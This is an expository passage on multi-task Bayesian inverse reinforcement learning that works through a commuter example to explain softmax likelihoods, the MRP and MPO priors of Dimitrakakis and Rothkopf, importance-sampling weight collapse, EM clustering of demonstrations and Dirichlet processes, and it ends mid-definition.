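# Learning preferences across several tasks: Bayesian priors over rewards and policies, and Dirichlet process mixtures

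## What does it mean to learn preferences from several tasks at once?

Multi-task preference learning is a group of statistical methods that infer what people want by analysing several records of their behaviour together. Each record, or demonstration, lists the situations someone was in and what they did in each. Each demonstration reflects an unknown set of preferences. The methods assume that these sets have something in common, because they belong to one person or to similar people, and they estimate both the common pattern and the preferences behind each demonstration.

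Much of the interest in learning human preferences comes from the wish to build them into machines. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that writing preferences out by hand is often infeasible, and they list systems that infer them from behaviour instead, such as Google Maps navigation. Choi and Kim (2012), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, start from the problem that data from one person may be very sparse, while data from a crowd may mix different preferences.

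### A commuter and two roads

The usual model of behaviour in this field is a Markov decision process. It consists of states (the situations a person can be in), actions, transition probabilities, a reward function and a discount factor. For example, a commuter's states might be home, clear motorway, traffic jam, river road and office. At home, the commuter has two actions. Choosing the motorway leads to a clear road with probability 0.8 and a jam with probability 0.2, while choosing the river always leads to the river road. From any road, the commuter can only drive on to the office, where the trip ends. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action.

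The reward function gives each state a number, and the model assumes the commuter tries to collect as much reward as possible. A commuter in a hurry might have reward X, which is 5 for the clear motorway, 2 for the river road and 0 for everything else. A commuter who likes the view might have reward Y, which is 3 for the river road, 2 for the clear motorway and 0 for everything else. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 (0.9 in this example), makes later rewards count for less. A reward one step away is multiplied by γ, and a reward two steps away by γ².

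A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The optimal policy collects the most discounted reward on average. Finding it requires Q*(s,a), the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. At home, under reward X, Q* is 0.9 × (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0) = 3.6 for the motorway and 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 for the river road. Under reward Y, it is 1.44 for the motorway and 2.7 for the river road. An optimal commuter with reward X therefore always takes the motorway, and one with reward Y never does.

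### From choices back to rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for the reward that explains an agent's behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for a good policy. In 1998, Stuart Russell posed the IRL problem as finding the reward function an agent is optimizing, given measurements of its behaviour and of what it senses, and a model of its environment. Engineers already knew essentially the same problem as inverse optimal control, which Bajgar and colleagues trace to Kalman in 1964.

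In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell gave early algorithms for the case where the observed behaviour is optimal. This is a strong assumption to make about a commuter. If someone with reward X takes the river road even one morning, their behaviour is not optimal, and the only rewards that exactly fit a record of both choices are those that make the two roads equally good.

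Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), replaced the demand for optimal behaviour with a probability. In their model a person is more likely to take an action the higher its value, and mistakes become less likely the more they cost. Written out, this is the softmax policy:

P(a | s, R) = exp(c · Q*(s,a)) / Σ_b exp(c · Q*(s,b))

Here R is the reward function, Q* is its value function, and the sum runs over every action b available in state s. The inverse temperature c (also written α, β or η) measures how reliably the person takes the best action. At c = 0 every action is equally likely, and as c grows the person comes closer to always choosing the best one. Ramachandran and Amir also assume that the person is trying to maximize reward, not merely exploring, and that the person's policy stays the same throughout. Because the policy is fixed, an observer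 can multiply the probabilities of the individual choices to get the probability of the whole record D.

Bayes' rule then turns that probability around:

P(R | D) = P(D | R) · P(R) / P(D)

P(R) is the prior, the probability we assign to each reward function before seeing any behaviour. P(D | R) is the likelihood, which comes from the softmax policy. The result, P(R | D), is the posterior. P(D) is the same for every reward function and only makes the posterior sum to one.

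The commuter shows how this works. Let X and Y be the only candidates, equally likely beforehand, and let c be 1. The softmax formula gives a commuter with reward X a 0.858 chance of taking the motorway, and a commuter with reward Y a 0.221 chance. After one trip by motorway, the probability of X is

(0.858 × 0.5) / (0.858 × 0.5 + 0.221 × 0.5) = 0.795.

A second motorway trip raises it to 0.938. If the commuter takes the river road on the third day, it falls to 0.733. These figures depend on c. With c = 3, the first trip alone would have put the probability of X at 0.978, because a commuter that reliable would hardly ever take the wrong road by accident.

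Real problems have far more than two candidate rewards, so Ramachandran and Amir sample from the posterior with a Markov chain Monte Carlo method, which moves from one possible reward to the next and visits each in proportion to its posterior probability. They also prove that the policy with the lowest expected loss is the optimal policy for the average of the posterior rewards. After the three trips above, the average reward is about 4.20 for the clear motorway and 2.27 for the river road, and an assistant choosing for the commuter should still pick the motorway, which has a value of 3.02 against 2.04 for the river road.

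The prior is harder to justify than the rest. Ramachandran and Amir suggest several: a uniform distribution for an analyst who knows nothing, a Gaussian or Laplace distribution when most states have negligible reward, and a Beta distribution when a few goal states have a large reward. In *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015) say that a prior softens the effect of a finite dataset, which helps if the prior is roughly right. With little data, the prior can determine the conclusion. Suppose the only recorded trip is by the river road. The probability of X is then 0.15 with an even prior, but 0.62 with a prior that gives X a probability of 0.90. To find a sensible prior for one commuter, an analyst might reasonably look at what other commuters do.

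### Several goals or several people

In this field, a task is one unknown reward function together with the behaviour it produces. In *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011) give two interpretations of a set of tasks. One person may be pursuing different goals, like a commuter who hurries on weekdays and takes the scenic road on Sundays. Or different people may be doing the same job with different preferences, like ten drivers making the same trip. The mathematics is the same for both, because each demonstration gets its own reward function and the formulas contain nothing to identify whose it is. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf suggest using these interpretations to study the motivations of subjects in behavioural experiments and to learn from several teachers who solve one problem in different ways.

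The meaning of the common pattern depends on whether the demonstrations come from one person or many. If they come from one person, the pattern describes the range of that person's goals, and a prediction for an unseen task is a guess about what they will want next. With many people, it describes how preferences vary from person to person, and the prediction is about someone new. One person's goals may also come in runs, such as five hurried days followed by two slow ones, and a model that ignores the order of the demonstrations cannot use this information.

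The readings are hard to separate in practice. Choi and Kim assume that the reward stays fixed within a demonstration, but not that anyone knows who produced each demonstration or how many people there were. They also point out that one person's reward may change with the situation. Interest in this has lasted, and *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* (2025) counts models of behaviour with several hidden intentions among the most notable recent advances in IRL.

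### Separate, pooled or drawn from a population

Given demonstrations from several tasks, an analyst could run Bayesian IRL on each one separately, so that nothing learned about one commuter affects the estimate for another. This is safe when every record is long, but Choi and Kim object that a short record may hold too little data to determine a reward, so the analyst must again rely on a prior picked by hand.

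Pooling goes to the other extreme and treats all the demonstrations as one person's. This makes the best use of the data if everyone has the same reward, but the result can be badly wrong if they do not. Suppose one commuter always uses the motorway and another always uses the river road. Pooling five days of trips from each gives a posterior probability of 0.85 that both have reward Y. Pooling twenty days from each raises it to 0.999, so more data strengthens the wrong conclusion. Y is more probable only because the two roads are closer in value under it, which makes choosing the worse road less surprising. Fitting the two commuters separately would have identified both rewards with a probability above 0.99 after five days.

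When the candidate rewards form a continuum, pooling data from different individuals tends to produce a compromise. Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, describe this as an averaged reward that fits none of the individuals well.

Gelman and Hill's textbook chapter *Multilevel Linear Models* uses radon levels in houses to explain a compromise that statisticians have long used. One can compute a single average for all counties, estimate each county separately, or fit a multilevel model that compromises between the two. For preferences, the compromise is to assume that each task's reward comes from a population of rewards, and that the population is itself unknown.

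Such a model has three levels. A population fixes how common each reward is. Each task gets its reward at random from that population. Each demonstration then follows from its reward through the softmax policy. Because nobody knows the population, it needs a prior of its own, which is called a hyperprior. Bayes' rule applies to the population just as it did to a single reward:

P(population | all data) ∝ P(population) × Π_m Σ_R P(d_m | R) · P(R | population)

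The sum measures how well the population accounts for demonstration d_m, allowing for every reward that could explain it. The product combines these sums across all the demonstrations.

A small example shows what this adds. Suppose there are only two possible populations. In population A, 90% of tasks have reward X. In population B, 10% do. Both are equally likely beforehand. Now three tasks come in, and each has a record long enough to leave no real doubt that its reward is X. The probability of population A becomes

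(0.5 × 0.9³) / (0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³) = 0.729 / 0.730 = 0.9986.

A fourth task with no data then has reward X with probability 0.9986 × 0.9 + 0.0014 × 0.1, or about 0.90. The table shows the intermediate steps.

| Tasks that clearly showed X | Probability of population A | Probability that the next task has X |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.988 | 0.890 |
| 3 | 0.9986 | 0.899 |

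Fitting each task alone would leave the probability of X in the fourth task at 0.50, while pooling all the tasks would raise it to almost 1. In the population model, it can never exceed 0.90, however many tasks show X, because even population A includes people who want something else.

This is also where the prior of 0.90 in the earlier example could have come from. If the fourth commuter is observed on only one day and takes the river road, the probability that they have reward X is 0.62. An analyst with no data on other commuters would have put it at 0.15. Two more river trips lower the 0.62 to 0.05. The influence of the other tasks is large at first and shrinks as the commuter's own record grows.

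The evidence from each of the three tasks need not be conclusive on its own either. If each of the first three commuters had made just one trip, by motorway, the probability of population A would already be 0.956, and the probability that a fourth commuter has reward X would be 0.86.

The analyst must still choose a prior, but at a higher level, where it is called the hyperprior. This choice affects the result. If we add a third possible population, in which half of all tasks have reward X, and make the three populations equally likely, the same three clear tasks imply a probability of 0.84 instead of 0.90 that the fourth has reward X.

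Empirical Bayes avoids a full posterior over populations by choosing a single population prior using some criterion, such as the best fit to the data. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf distinguish this from the hierarchical Bayes approach, which they follow. In the two-population example, the difference is noticeable after one task. Choosing the best-fitting population, A, gives a prediction of 0.90, while the hierarchical approach gives 0.82 because one task is weak evidence about a whole population. After three tasks, the difference is negligible.

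### How the idea reached IRL

Hierarchical models were used in statistics, and then in machine learning, before they were applied to learning preferences from several tasks. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf credit Robbins with empirical Bayes (1955) and cite a 1998 paper by Heskes that combined hierarchical Bayes with multi-task learning.

Researchers applied the idea to reinforcement learning before they applied it to IRL. In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Wilson, Fern and colleagues, 2007), an agent faces a sequence of Markov decision processes drawn at random from a fixed but unknown distribution. The agent learns the distribution as it goes and uses it as an informed prior for each new process. *Bayesian Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Lazaric and Ghavamzadeh, 2010) places the common prior on value functions instead of processes, because quite different processes can have similar values.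 It is meant for tasks with only a few samples each, and it gives one model for tasks of a single kind and another for tasks that fall into an unknown number of kinds. In both papers the learner acts for itself and sees the rewards it collects, whereas an IRL learner watches someone else and has to infer the rewards and their distribution from actions alone.

The first paper Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf know of that estimates utilities for several tasks together is a 2009 paper by Birlutiu, Groot and Heskes, which deals with stated preferences rather than behaviour over time. In 2011 Babeş and colleagues grouped demonstrations by reward, using a clustering method that requires the number of groups in advance. That same year, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf placed an unknown common prior jointly over rewards and policies. Choi and Kim objected in 2012 that this approach still estimates a separate reward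 for every demonstration and does not try to group demonstrations that share one. They instead used a Dirichlet process, a prior that lets separate tasks have exactly the same reward and does not require the number of distinct rewards in advance.

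## How does a joint prior over rewards and policies work?

A joint prior over rewards and policies is a probability distribution over pairs, each containing a reward function and the policy of someone who has that reward. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf use pairs because a reward alone does not determine behaviour. For example, two commuters may be in an equal hurry, yet one takes the slower road far more often. A model of commuters therefore has to include both what people want and how well they act on it.

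### The general model

The hyperprior η is a distribution over possible joint priors. One joint prior, φ, describes the population. Each task m has a reward R_m and a policy π_m drawn from φ, and the policy produces the demonstration d_m. The tasks either share one environment or have environments drawn from the same distribution. The analyst chooses η, observes the demonstrations, and has to infer φ and each task's reward and policy.

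Suppose first that the analyst knows φ. Bayes' rule then gives

φ(R_1, π_1, …, R_M, π_M | D) = Π_m φ(R_m, π_m | d_m)

Each factor contains a single demonstration, so the posterior splits into M separate problems. Years of other commuters' trips would not change the estimate for one commuter, because the analyst could only use them to learn what the population is like, and already knows that.

When φ is unknown, the demonstrations turn the hyperprior into a posterior η(φ | D), just as they changed the probabilities of populations A and B in the earlier example. The estimate for task m then averages over populations:

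P(R_m, π_m | D) = ∫ φ(R_m, π_m | d_m) dη(φ | D)

The other tasks' demonstrations enter this formula only through η(φ | D), so one task's demonstrations are informative about another only because the population is unknown.

In the simplest case, the list of candidate rewards is finite. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf point out that the population of rewards is then a list of proportions, and that a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over ways of dividing a total of 1 into shares, can serve as its hyperprior. Suppose the commuter's reward is either X (in a hurry) or Y (likes the view), and every split of the population between them is equally likely beforehand. If the reward is clear in n tasks and is X in n_X of them, the next task has reward X with probability (n_X + 1)/(n + 2). After three clear cases of X, this probability is 0.80. An analyst who already knew that the population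 was evenly split would still put it at 0.50.

### Reward first, then policy

The multitask reward-policy prior, or MRP, is the closer of the paper's two models to ordinary Bayesian IRL. It splits φ into a distribution ψ over rewards and a distribution ξ over the policies that go with a given reward:

(ψ, ξ) ~ η,  R_m ~ ψ,  π_m ~ ξ(· | R_m)

The sign ~ marks a random draw. A reward and an inverse temperature c together determine the softmax policy, so a distribution over c is enough to define ξ. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf use a Gamma distribution, which covers the positive numbers and has two parameters. The hyperprior also covers these parameters, so the tasks provide information about reliability too. If most recorded drivers rarely take the worse road, a new driver is probably also reliable.

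ψ and ξ are independent under the hyperprior, but data can make them dependent. For example, a commuter who keeps switching roads may have little preference between them, or may have a strong preference but choose carelessly. The switching makes it unlikely that the commuter both has a strong preference and chooses carefully, so beliefs about the reward now affect beliefs about c.

MRP extends a model for a single demonstrator from Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011). Their paper, *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, treats IRL as a case of preference elicitation, the older statistical problem of inferring from someone's choices which events they prefer and by how much. They object that Ramachandran and Amir's method has no separate prior on policies, and that the way it ties rewards to actions, through an exponential of summed action values, is ad hoc. Their own model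 has a prior on rewards and, for each reward, a prior on policies.

In the experiments, each reward was a set of independent values with uniform priors between 0 and 1, and c had a Gamma prior with both parameters set to 1. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis ran the sampler for 10,000 steps and discarded the first 2,000. Averaged over 100 randomly generated environments, the best policy for the inferred reward collected more of the demonstrator's own reward than the demonstrator did. This is possible because the learner can recover the goal from noisy behaviour and then pursue it without the noise. Three earlier methods did not improve on the demonstrator on average. However, the simulated demonstrators followed a softmax policy, as the model assumes, so the result is weak evidence about how well the method would work with people who err in other ways. They also tried a version that estimates the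 sequence of rewards the demonstrator received, which beat the demonstrator less consistently.

### A reward as shares of a fixed total

For the multitask version, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf changed the prior on a single reward function. They require the rewards of all states to be non-negative and to sum to 1. A reward function therefore divides a fixed total among the states, and its prior can be a Dirichlet distribution.

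This Dirichlet distribution has one positive parameter a_i for each state, and its density is proportional to Π_i x_i^(a_i − 1), where x_i is state i's share of the reward. On average, this share is a_i divided by the sum of all the parameters. In the commuter's problem, which has five states, setting every parameter to 1 makes all divisions of the reward equally likely. At 0.1, most of the reward usually falls on one or two states, and at 100, each state gets close to a fifth.

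The parameters determine which states tend to carry reward across tasks, so they describe the population. In one experiment, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf drew the parameters from Gamma distributions and then drew each task's reward from the resulting Dirichlet distribution. Choi and Kim's Dirichlet process groups tasks instead of spreading one reward over states.

The fixed total also helps to separate the reward from c. The softmax policy depends on c and the action values only through their product, and doubling every reward doubles every action value. If rewards can have any size, doubling a commuter's rewards and halving c leaves the behavior unchanged, so the two descriptions can't be distinguished with any amount of data. Fixing the total rules out such rescaling.

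For example, reward X was 5 for the clear motorway and 2 for the river road, with c = 1. Expressed as shares, these rewards become 5/7 and 2/7, with c = 7. The difference in value between the roads, multiplied by c, is 1.8 in both cases, so the commuter still takes the motorway with probability 0.858. The prior on c has to suit the new scale, because c = 1 on that scale would describe someone who takes the motorway only 56% of the time.

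The Dirichlet prior does not separate the reward from c quite as clearly as Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf say. Adding the same amount to every state's reward does not change any choice in a problem that continues indefinitely, or in the commuter's problem, where every trip has the same number of steps. Adding 1 to all five states under reward X and rescaling gives shares of 1/2 for the clear motorway, 1/4 for the river road and 1/12 for each of the others. A commuter with this reward and c = 12 also takes the motorway with probability 0.858. A flatter reward with a higher c can therefore still produce the same choices as a more uneven reward with a lower c, and which of the two is judged more probable depends on the prior.

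### Estimating the rewards by sampling

The posterior has no simple formula, so Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf approximate it by sampling. Algorithm 1 in their paper draws guesses from the prior and weights each guess by how well it accounts for the data:

1. Draw a population from the hyperprior, consisting of a distribution ψ over rewards and a Gamma distribution over c.
2. For each task, draw a reward and a value of c from that population.
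3. Solve the decision process for each of these rewards, form the softmax policy, and compute p_m, the probability that this policy gives to the actions recorded in task m.
4. Multiply the p_m of all the tasks to get the weight of the whole sample.
5. Repeat K times, then divide the weights by their sum so that they add up to 1.

The weighted samples approximate the posterior over populations. The estimated reward for task m is the weighted average of the K rewards drawn for it. With M tasks, the procedure has to solve K × M decision processes.

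Line 4 of the algorithm, as printed, mistakenly draws the reward from ξ. It should use ψ, because in this model rewards come from ψ and policies from ξ. Line 2 has also just set ξ to a Gamma distribution, whose draws are single positive numbers and cannot serve as reward functions over several states. The mistake probably comes from the single-task paper, where Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis use ξ for the reward prior and ψ for the policy prior.

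A more serious difficulty is that the weight is a product over tasks, so a sample gets a high weight only if it fits every task well. This becomes rare as tasks are added. Suppose each of 20 commuters has a record long enough to leave no doubt whether the reward is X or Y, and the sampler picks X or Y for each with equal probability. The chance that a sample is right about all 20 is 1 in 1,048,576. The best of 10,000 samples would typically be right about 18, and the algorithm would give most of the weight to a few samples that are wrong about some commuters.

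This count agrees with a general result about importance sampling, which draws samples from one distribution and reweights them towards another. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that, in a fairly general setting, about exp(D) samples are necessary and sufficient. Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the target (here the posterior) lies from the distribution that supplies the samples (here the prior). Learning for certain which of two equally likely rewards a commuter has contributes ln 2 to D. With 20 independent commuters, D is 20 ln 2, and exp(20 ln 2) is again 1,048,576.

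With weaker evidence, the problem grows more slowly but does not disappear. If each commuter's record is one motorway trip, the probability of that record is 0.858 under X and 0.221 under Y. The effective sample size, the number of equally weighted samples that would be as informative, measures the loss of precision. For 10,000 samples, it is about 7,400 with one commuter, 500 with ten and 25 with twenty. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) relates the effective sample size to another measure of distance, the chi-squared divergence, and examines how many samples are needed as a problem gains dimensions or its observations become less noisy. In MRP, more tasks add dimensions, and longer records have an effect similar to less noisy observations.

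Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf acknowledge that the weighting step is an obstacle to a guarantee for any finite number of samples. As an alternative, they offer a Metropolis–Hastings sampler, which proposes changes to the current guess and accepts or rejects each one. They also mention Gibbs sampling, which updates one part of the guess at a time. When the population is held fixed, changing one commuter's reward at a time helps because only that commuter's record affects the choice.

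Part of the waste is also avoidable. In the posterior over populations, each task contributes an average over all the rewards that could explain it, and Algorithm 1 replaces that average with one random draw. If there are only a few candidate rewards, an analyst can compute the averages exactly and sample only the population and its settings for c.

### Policy first, then reward

The multitask policy optimality (MPO) prior reverses the order by first inferring the policy directly from the actions, then inferring which rewards would make that policy nearly optimal. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf introduce it because they find a parametric form such as the softmax "rather awkward and hard to justify" and consider it more natural to state a belief about how close to optimal a person's behaviour is.

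The method first updates a prior over policies on the demonstration, without involving a reward. *Learning to Play Games from Multiple Imperfect Teachers* (Karlsson, 2014), a master's thesis that implements MPO, gives each state a Dirichlet prior over its actions and adds 1 to an action's parameter every time the demonstrator takes it. If the parameters for the commuter's two roads both start at 1, two motorway trips and one river trip raise them to 3 and 2. The average policy in the posterior then takes the motorway with probability 3/5.

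Next, the method compares policies with rewards. The shortfall of a policy π under a reward R is

loss(π, R) = max over s of [ V*_R(s) − V^π_R(s) ]

where V^π_R(s) is the discounted reward expected from state s under π, and V*_R(s) is the most that any policy could expect. A policy is ε-optimal if its shortfall is below ε. The analyst supplies a prior β over ε, for instance an exponential distribution, which makes large values progressively less likely. For a given ε, the model divides belief among the rewards for which the policy is ε-optimal, in proportion to base weights that the analyst also chooses, and gives nothing to the rest. Averaging over ε yields the probability of each reward given the policy:

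P(R | π) = ∫ P(R | ε, π) dβ(ε)

A final average over the posterior policies gives P(R | D).

Suppose a policy has shortfalls of 0, 0.5 and 2 under rewards R1, R2 and R3. Let the base weights be equal and let β be an exponential distribution with rate 2, so that ε exceeds x with probability exp(−2x).

| Range of ε | Prior probability | Rewards that qualify | Probability for each |
|---|---|---|---|
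| 0 to 0.5 | 0.632 | R1 | 0.632 |
| 0.5 to 2 | 0.350 | R1, R2 | 0.175 |
| above 2 | 0.018 | R1, R2, R3 | 0.006 |

Adding up each reward's entries gives 0.813 for R1, 0.181 for R2 and 0.006 for R3. With a finite set of rewards, the integral is always a short sum like this, because the set of qualifying rewards changes only when ε passes one of the shortfalls.

The printed formulas need two small corrections before they can be implemented. First, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf average over K sampled policies in one line but omit the division by K in the next, so their final expression gives probabilities that sum to K instead of 1. Karlsson repeats the omission. Second, if no reward on the list has a shortfall of zero, no reward qualifies when ε is very small, and the formula divides zero by zero. One reasonable convention is to ignore those values of ε and rescale the rest.

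MPO and the softmax model can give noticeably different probabilities for the same data. After two motorway trips and one river trip, the softmax model with c = 1 gave reward X a probability of 0.73. Under MPO, a commuter who takes the motorway 60% of the time falls short by almost the same amount under either reward, 0.72 for X and 0.76 for Y. Averaging over the whole posterior of policies, with the same exponential prior and the convention just described, gives X a probability of only 0.53.

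More data does not close the gap. If the commuter takes the motorway every day for years, the probability of X approaches 1 under the softmax model. Under MPO, the policy becomes certain, but Y keeps a probability of 0.04 because always taking the motorway has a shortfall of 1.26 under Y, and the prior allows for shortfalls of that size. More data can establish what the person does, but in MPO only the prior determines what that implies about what the person wants. Whether this is a weakness depends on the kind of mistakes people make. The softmax model treats mistakes as independent, so it practically rules out a commuter who likes the river but takes the motorway every day out of habit, while MPO allows for that possibility.

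### What MPO passes between tasks

Algorithm 2, which applies MPO to several tasks, first draws N candidate rewards shared by all the tasks. In each of K rounds, it then draws a prior over policies from the hyperprior, together with a list of proportions for the N rewards. For each task in that round, it updates the prior on the task's own demonstration and draws one policy from the result. Finally, it uses each task's K policies to compute the probability of each reward for that task.

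This procedure does not use one demonstration as evidence about another. The tasks share a list of candidate rewards and a set of policy priors, but the algorithm never weights those priors by how well they explain the data. Deleting everybody else's trips would change the estimate for one commuter only through sampling noise. The proportions over the N rewards also have no effect, because the final formula does not use them.

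Karlsson implements the method in this form. He computes a separate posterior for each demonstrator and pools information across demonstrators only at the end, by averaging the resulting rewards. He assumes that individual rewards scatter around a common mean.

One could repair Algorithm 2 by weighting each policy prior by the probability it gives to all the demonstrations together, as the general model requires. This would let information pass between tasks, but only about policies. In MPO, the demonstration depends on the policy, and the reward is generated after the policy, so the distribution of rewards doesn't affect the probability of the data. If the hyperprior treats policies and optimality as independent, the distribution over rewards for a given policy stays the same however many tasks are observed.

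A repaired MPO could still learn that most people take the motorway. For a commuter with a short record, it would then infer a policy like everyone else's, and from that policy a similar reward. Unlike MRP, it could not learn directly that most people are in a hurry. The gains that Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf report from additional tasks come from MRP.

### How many samples MPO needs

MPO samples policies directly from their posterior, so all samples have equal weight and long demonstrations cause no trouble. In single-task tests, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf find that MPO works much better than MRP when demonstrations are long. However, MPO is slower per sample because it needs a table of shortfalls covering every combination of sampled policy and candidate reward.

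Direct sampling also allows a guarantee. Theorem 1 in their paper applies to a finite set of rewards with values between 0 and 1. It says that the expected error in the estimated value function V, taken at the state where the error is largest, is at most

(2 + ½ √(ln K)) / ((1 − γ) √K)

where K is the number of sampled policies. With γ = 0.95 and K = 10,000, the bound is 0.2 × (2 + 1.52), or about 0.70. Values in this case can be as large as 1/(1 − γ) = 20, so the guaranteed error is about 3.5% of the scale. A hundred times as many samples would bring it down to 0.08.

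The proof has a gap. It uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of K independent, bounded quantities is likely to stray from its expected value. For the estimated value at one state, the probability of an error larger than t is at most 2 exp(−2K(1 − γ)²t²). Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf apply this bound to a single state, chosen in advance, but state the conclusion for the largest error over all states. That does not follow, because each state has its own chance of a large error, and a large error at any state makes the maximum large.

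The standard fix is a union bound, which multiplies the failure probability by the number of states |S|. Carrying this factor through the rest of the proof replaces ln K in the theorem with ln K + 2 ln |S|. In the example, the bound rises from 0.70 to 0.75 with 5 states, 0.88 with a thousand, and 1.01 with a million. The theorem as stated lacks a proof, but a version with nearly the same numbers holds for any finite number of states.

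The bound can be too loose to help at the sample sizes people have used. Karlsson ran one of his experiments with 30 sampled policies and γ = 0.9, for which the original formula allows an error of 5.3 on a scale of 10. The theorem also covers only sampling error. It compares the estimate from K policies with the estimate from infinitely many, and would hold even if the commuter's real reward were missing from the list.

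### What the policy optimality prior still assumes

The case for MPO is that a belief about the quality of someone's behaviour is easier to state and defend than a formula for their mistakes. This seems right, since an analyst may well have a view on whether commuters usually choose a good road, and probably has none on whether their errors follow an exponential curve. But MPO also requires several other choices, some of which are hard to make.

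The prior on the shortfall depends on the scale of the rewards. A shortfall of 0.5 may be large or small, depending on how large values can get. Karlsson reports that the model was quite sensitive to its settings and required knowing the size of the value function in each domain. In one experiment he chose an exponential prior with rate 10, which puts roughly 40% of the probability on a shortfall below 0.05. A different environment would need a different rate.

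Taking the maximum over states also means that one poor choice in a state the demonstrator never visited can determine the shortfall. A demonstration usually covers only some states, and in the others a sampled policy comes from the prior and may be close to random. Karlsson restricted the calculation to states that appear in the demonstration. He also replaced the maximum, which was hard to predict, with a measure that combines the losses across states.

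The choice of which rewards to list matters even more. A reward that gives every state the same number makes all policies equally good, so its shortfall is zero whatever the person does. If the analyst adds such a reward to the three in the table, it and R1 each get a probability of 0.437, while R2 falls to 0.121 and R3 to 0.005. With MPO, the analyst cannot distinguish a person whose behaviour fits R1 perfectly from one who does not care about anything. The softmax model allows this distinction because an indifferent person would pick actions at random, which is very unlikely to produce a long run of consistent choices. Leaving out the constant reward only partly solves the problem, because almost constant rewards also have small shortfalls. The analyst has to leave those out too or give them low base weights.

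Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf also assume, to simplify the formulas, that the same prior over ε applies to every policy. Under this assumption, for example, a policy that always takes the same road is as likely to be near-optimal as one that picks a road at random, although many analysts would expect a consistent commuter to have a reason for the choice.

Finally, the method depends on the list of rewards being finite. Tossou and Dimitrakakis (2013), in *Probabilistic inverse reinforcement learning in unknown environments*, write that having to consider every reward for which a policy is ε-optimal makes inference hard in general. They replace the original model with one in which a single set of parameters defines both the optimal value function and the policy, with a softmax connecting values to actions. They then don't need to solve a decision process for every candidate reward or know how the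 environment works. With flat priors, finding the most probable parameters becomes a convex optimization problem, which a computer can solve reliably, but the result is a single estimate instead of a distribution over rewards.

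## How does a Dirichlet process sort demonstrations by shared reward?

A Dirichlet process lets several tasks have exactly the same reward, so an analyst who uses one has to work out which tasks share a reward as well as what the rewards are. If three commuters turn out to want the same thing, all their trips count as evidence about a single reward. The continuous priors that Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf used do not allow this, because two rewards drawn from them may be close but are practically never identical.

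### A fixed number of groups

The simplest way to sort demonstrations is to choose a number of groups, K, in advance. Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, assume that K or fewer rewards lie behind the demonstrations and that nobody has labelled which demonstration goes with which reward. With labels, the analyst could run ordinary IRL on each group. With the rewards, the analyst could work out the labels by Bayes' rule. Expectation-maximization (EM), a general method for fitting models when some data are missing, starts with random guesses and alternates between the two steps:

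1. **E step.** Compute the probability w_mk that demonstration d_m belongs to group k. It is proportional to ρ_k · P(d_m | R_k), where R_k is the group's current reward and ρ_k its current share of the demonstrations.
2. **M step.** Set each ρ_k to the average of w_mk over all demonstrations. Then choose the R_k that maximizes Σ_m w_mk · log P(d_m | R_k).

Suppose two groups currently have rewards X and Y and equal shares. A commuter with two motorway trips and one river trip then belongs to the first group with probability 0.73, the same probability that Bayesian IRL gave for reward X. In the M step, the commuter's record counts as 0.73 of a demonstration for the first group and 0.27 for the second.

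The M step is therefore IRL with weighted data. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues use gradient ascent, repeatedly adjusting the reward to make the demonstrations more probable. To keep the likelihood smooth, they replace the maximum over actions in the value function with an average that favours better actions. Other IRL methods can be used instead, and they tried six.

One test used 12 paths across a five-by-five grid with puddles. Five came from someone who avoids puddles and seven from someone who ignores them. With K set to 5, ten rounds of EM produced two distinct policies and three copies, and sorted the paths correctly. Paths that fitted both people received intermediate probabilities.

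The copies did no harm, but the researchers had to identify the two people by hand. They could not have used the fit to the data to settle on two groups, because the best achievable likelihood never falls as the number of groups, K, grows. For example, six groups fit exactly as well as five if the sixth has a copy of an existing reward, and a different reward for it might fit better.

According to *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026), a dissertation that builds on this EM formulation, the original method handles only discrete states with few features. The dissertation adapts EM to continuous data such as medical records. In *Inverse Reinforce Learning with Nonparametric Behavior Clustering*, Rajasekaran, Zhang and Fu (2017) keep the alternation between grouping and IRL but combine it with a clustering method that does not fix the number of groups.

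### What a Dirichlet process is

*Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL* (2020) describes a Dirichlet process as the usual choice when the number of rewards is unknown. Ferguson introduced the process in *A Bayesian Analysis of Some Nonparametric Problems* (1973) because he wanted a prior over probability distributions that was broad but still easy to update.

A Dirichlet process has two settings. The base distribution G0 is a distribution over single rewards, from which new rewards come. The concentration parameter α, a positive number, controls how readily they appear. Let G be the unknown population of rewards, and let G(B) be the share of tasks whose reward lies in a region B. Then G follows a Dirichlet process if, for every way of cutting the space of rewards into finitely many regions B_1, …, B_k,

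(G(B_1), …, G(B_k)) ~ Dirichlet(α·G0(B_1), …, α·G0(B_k))

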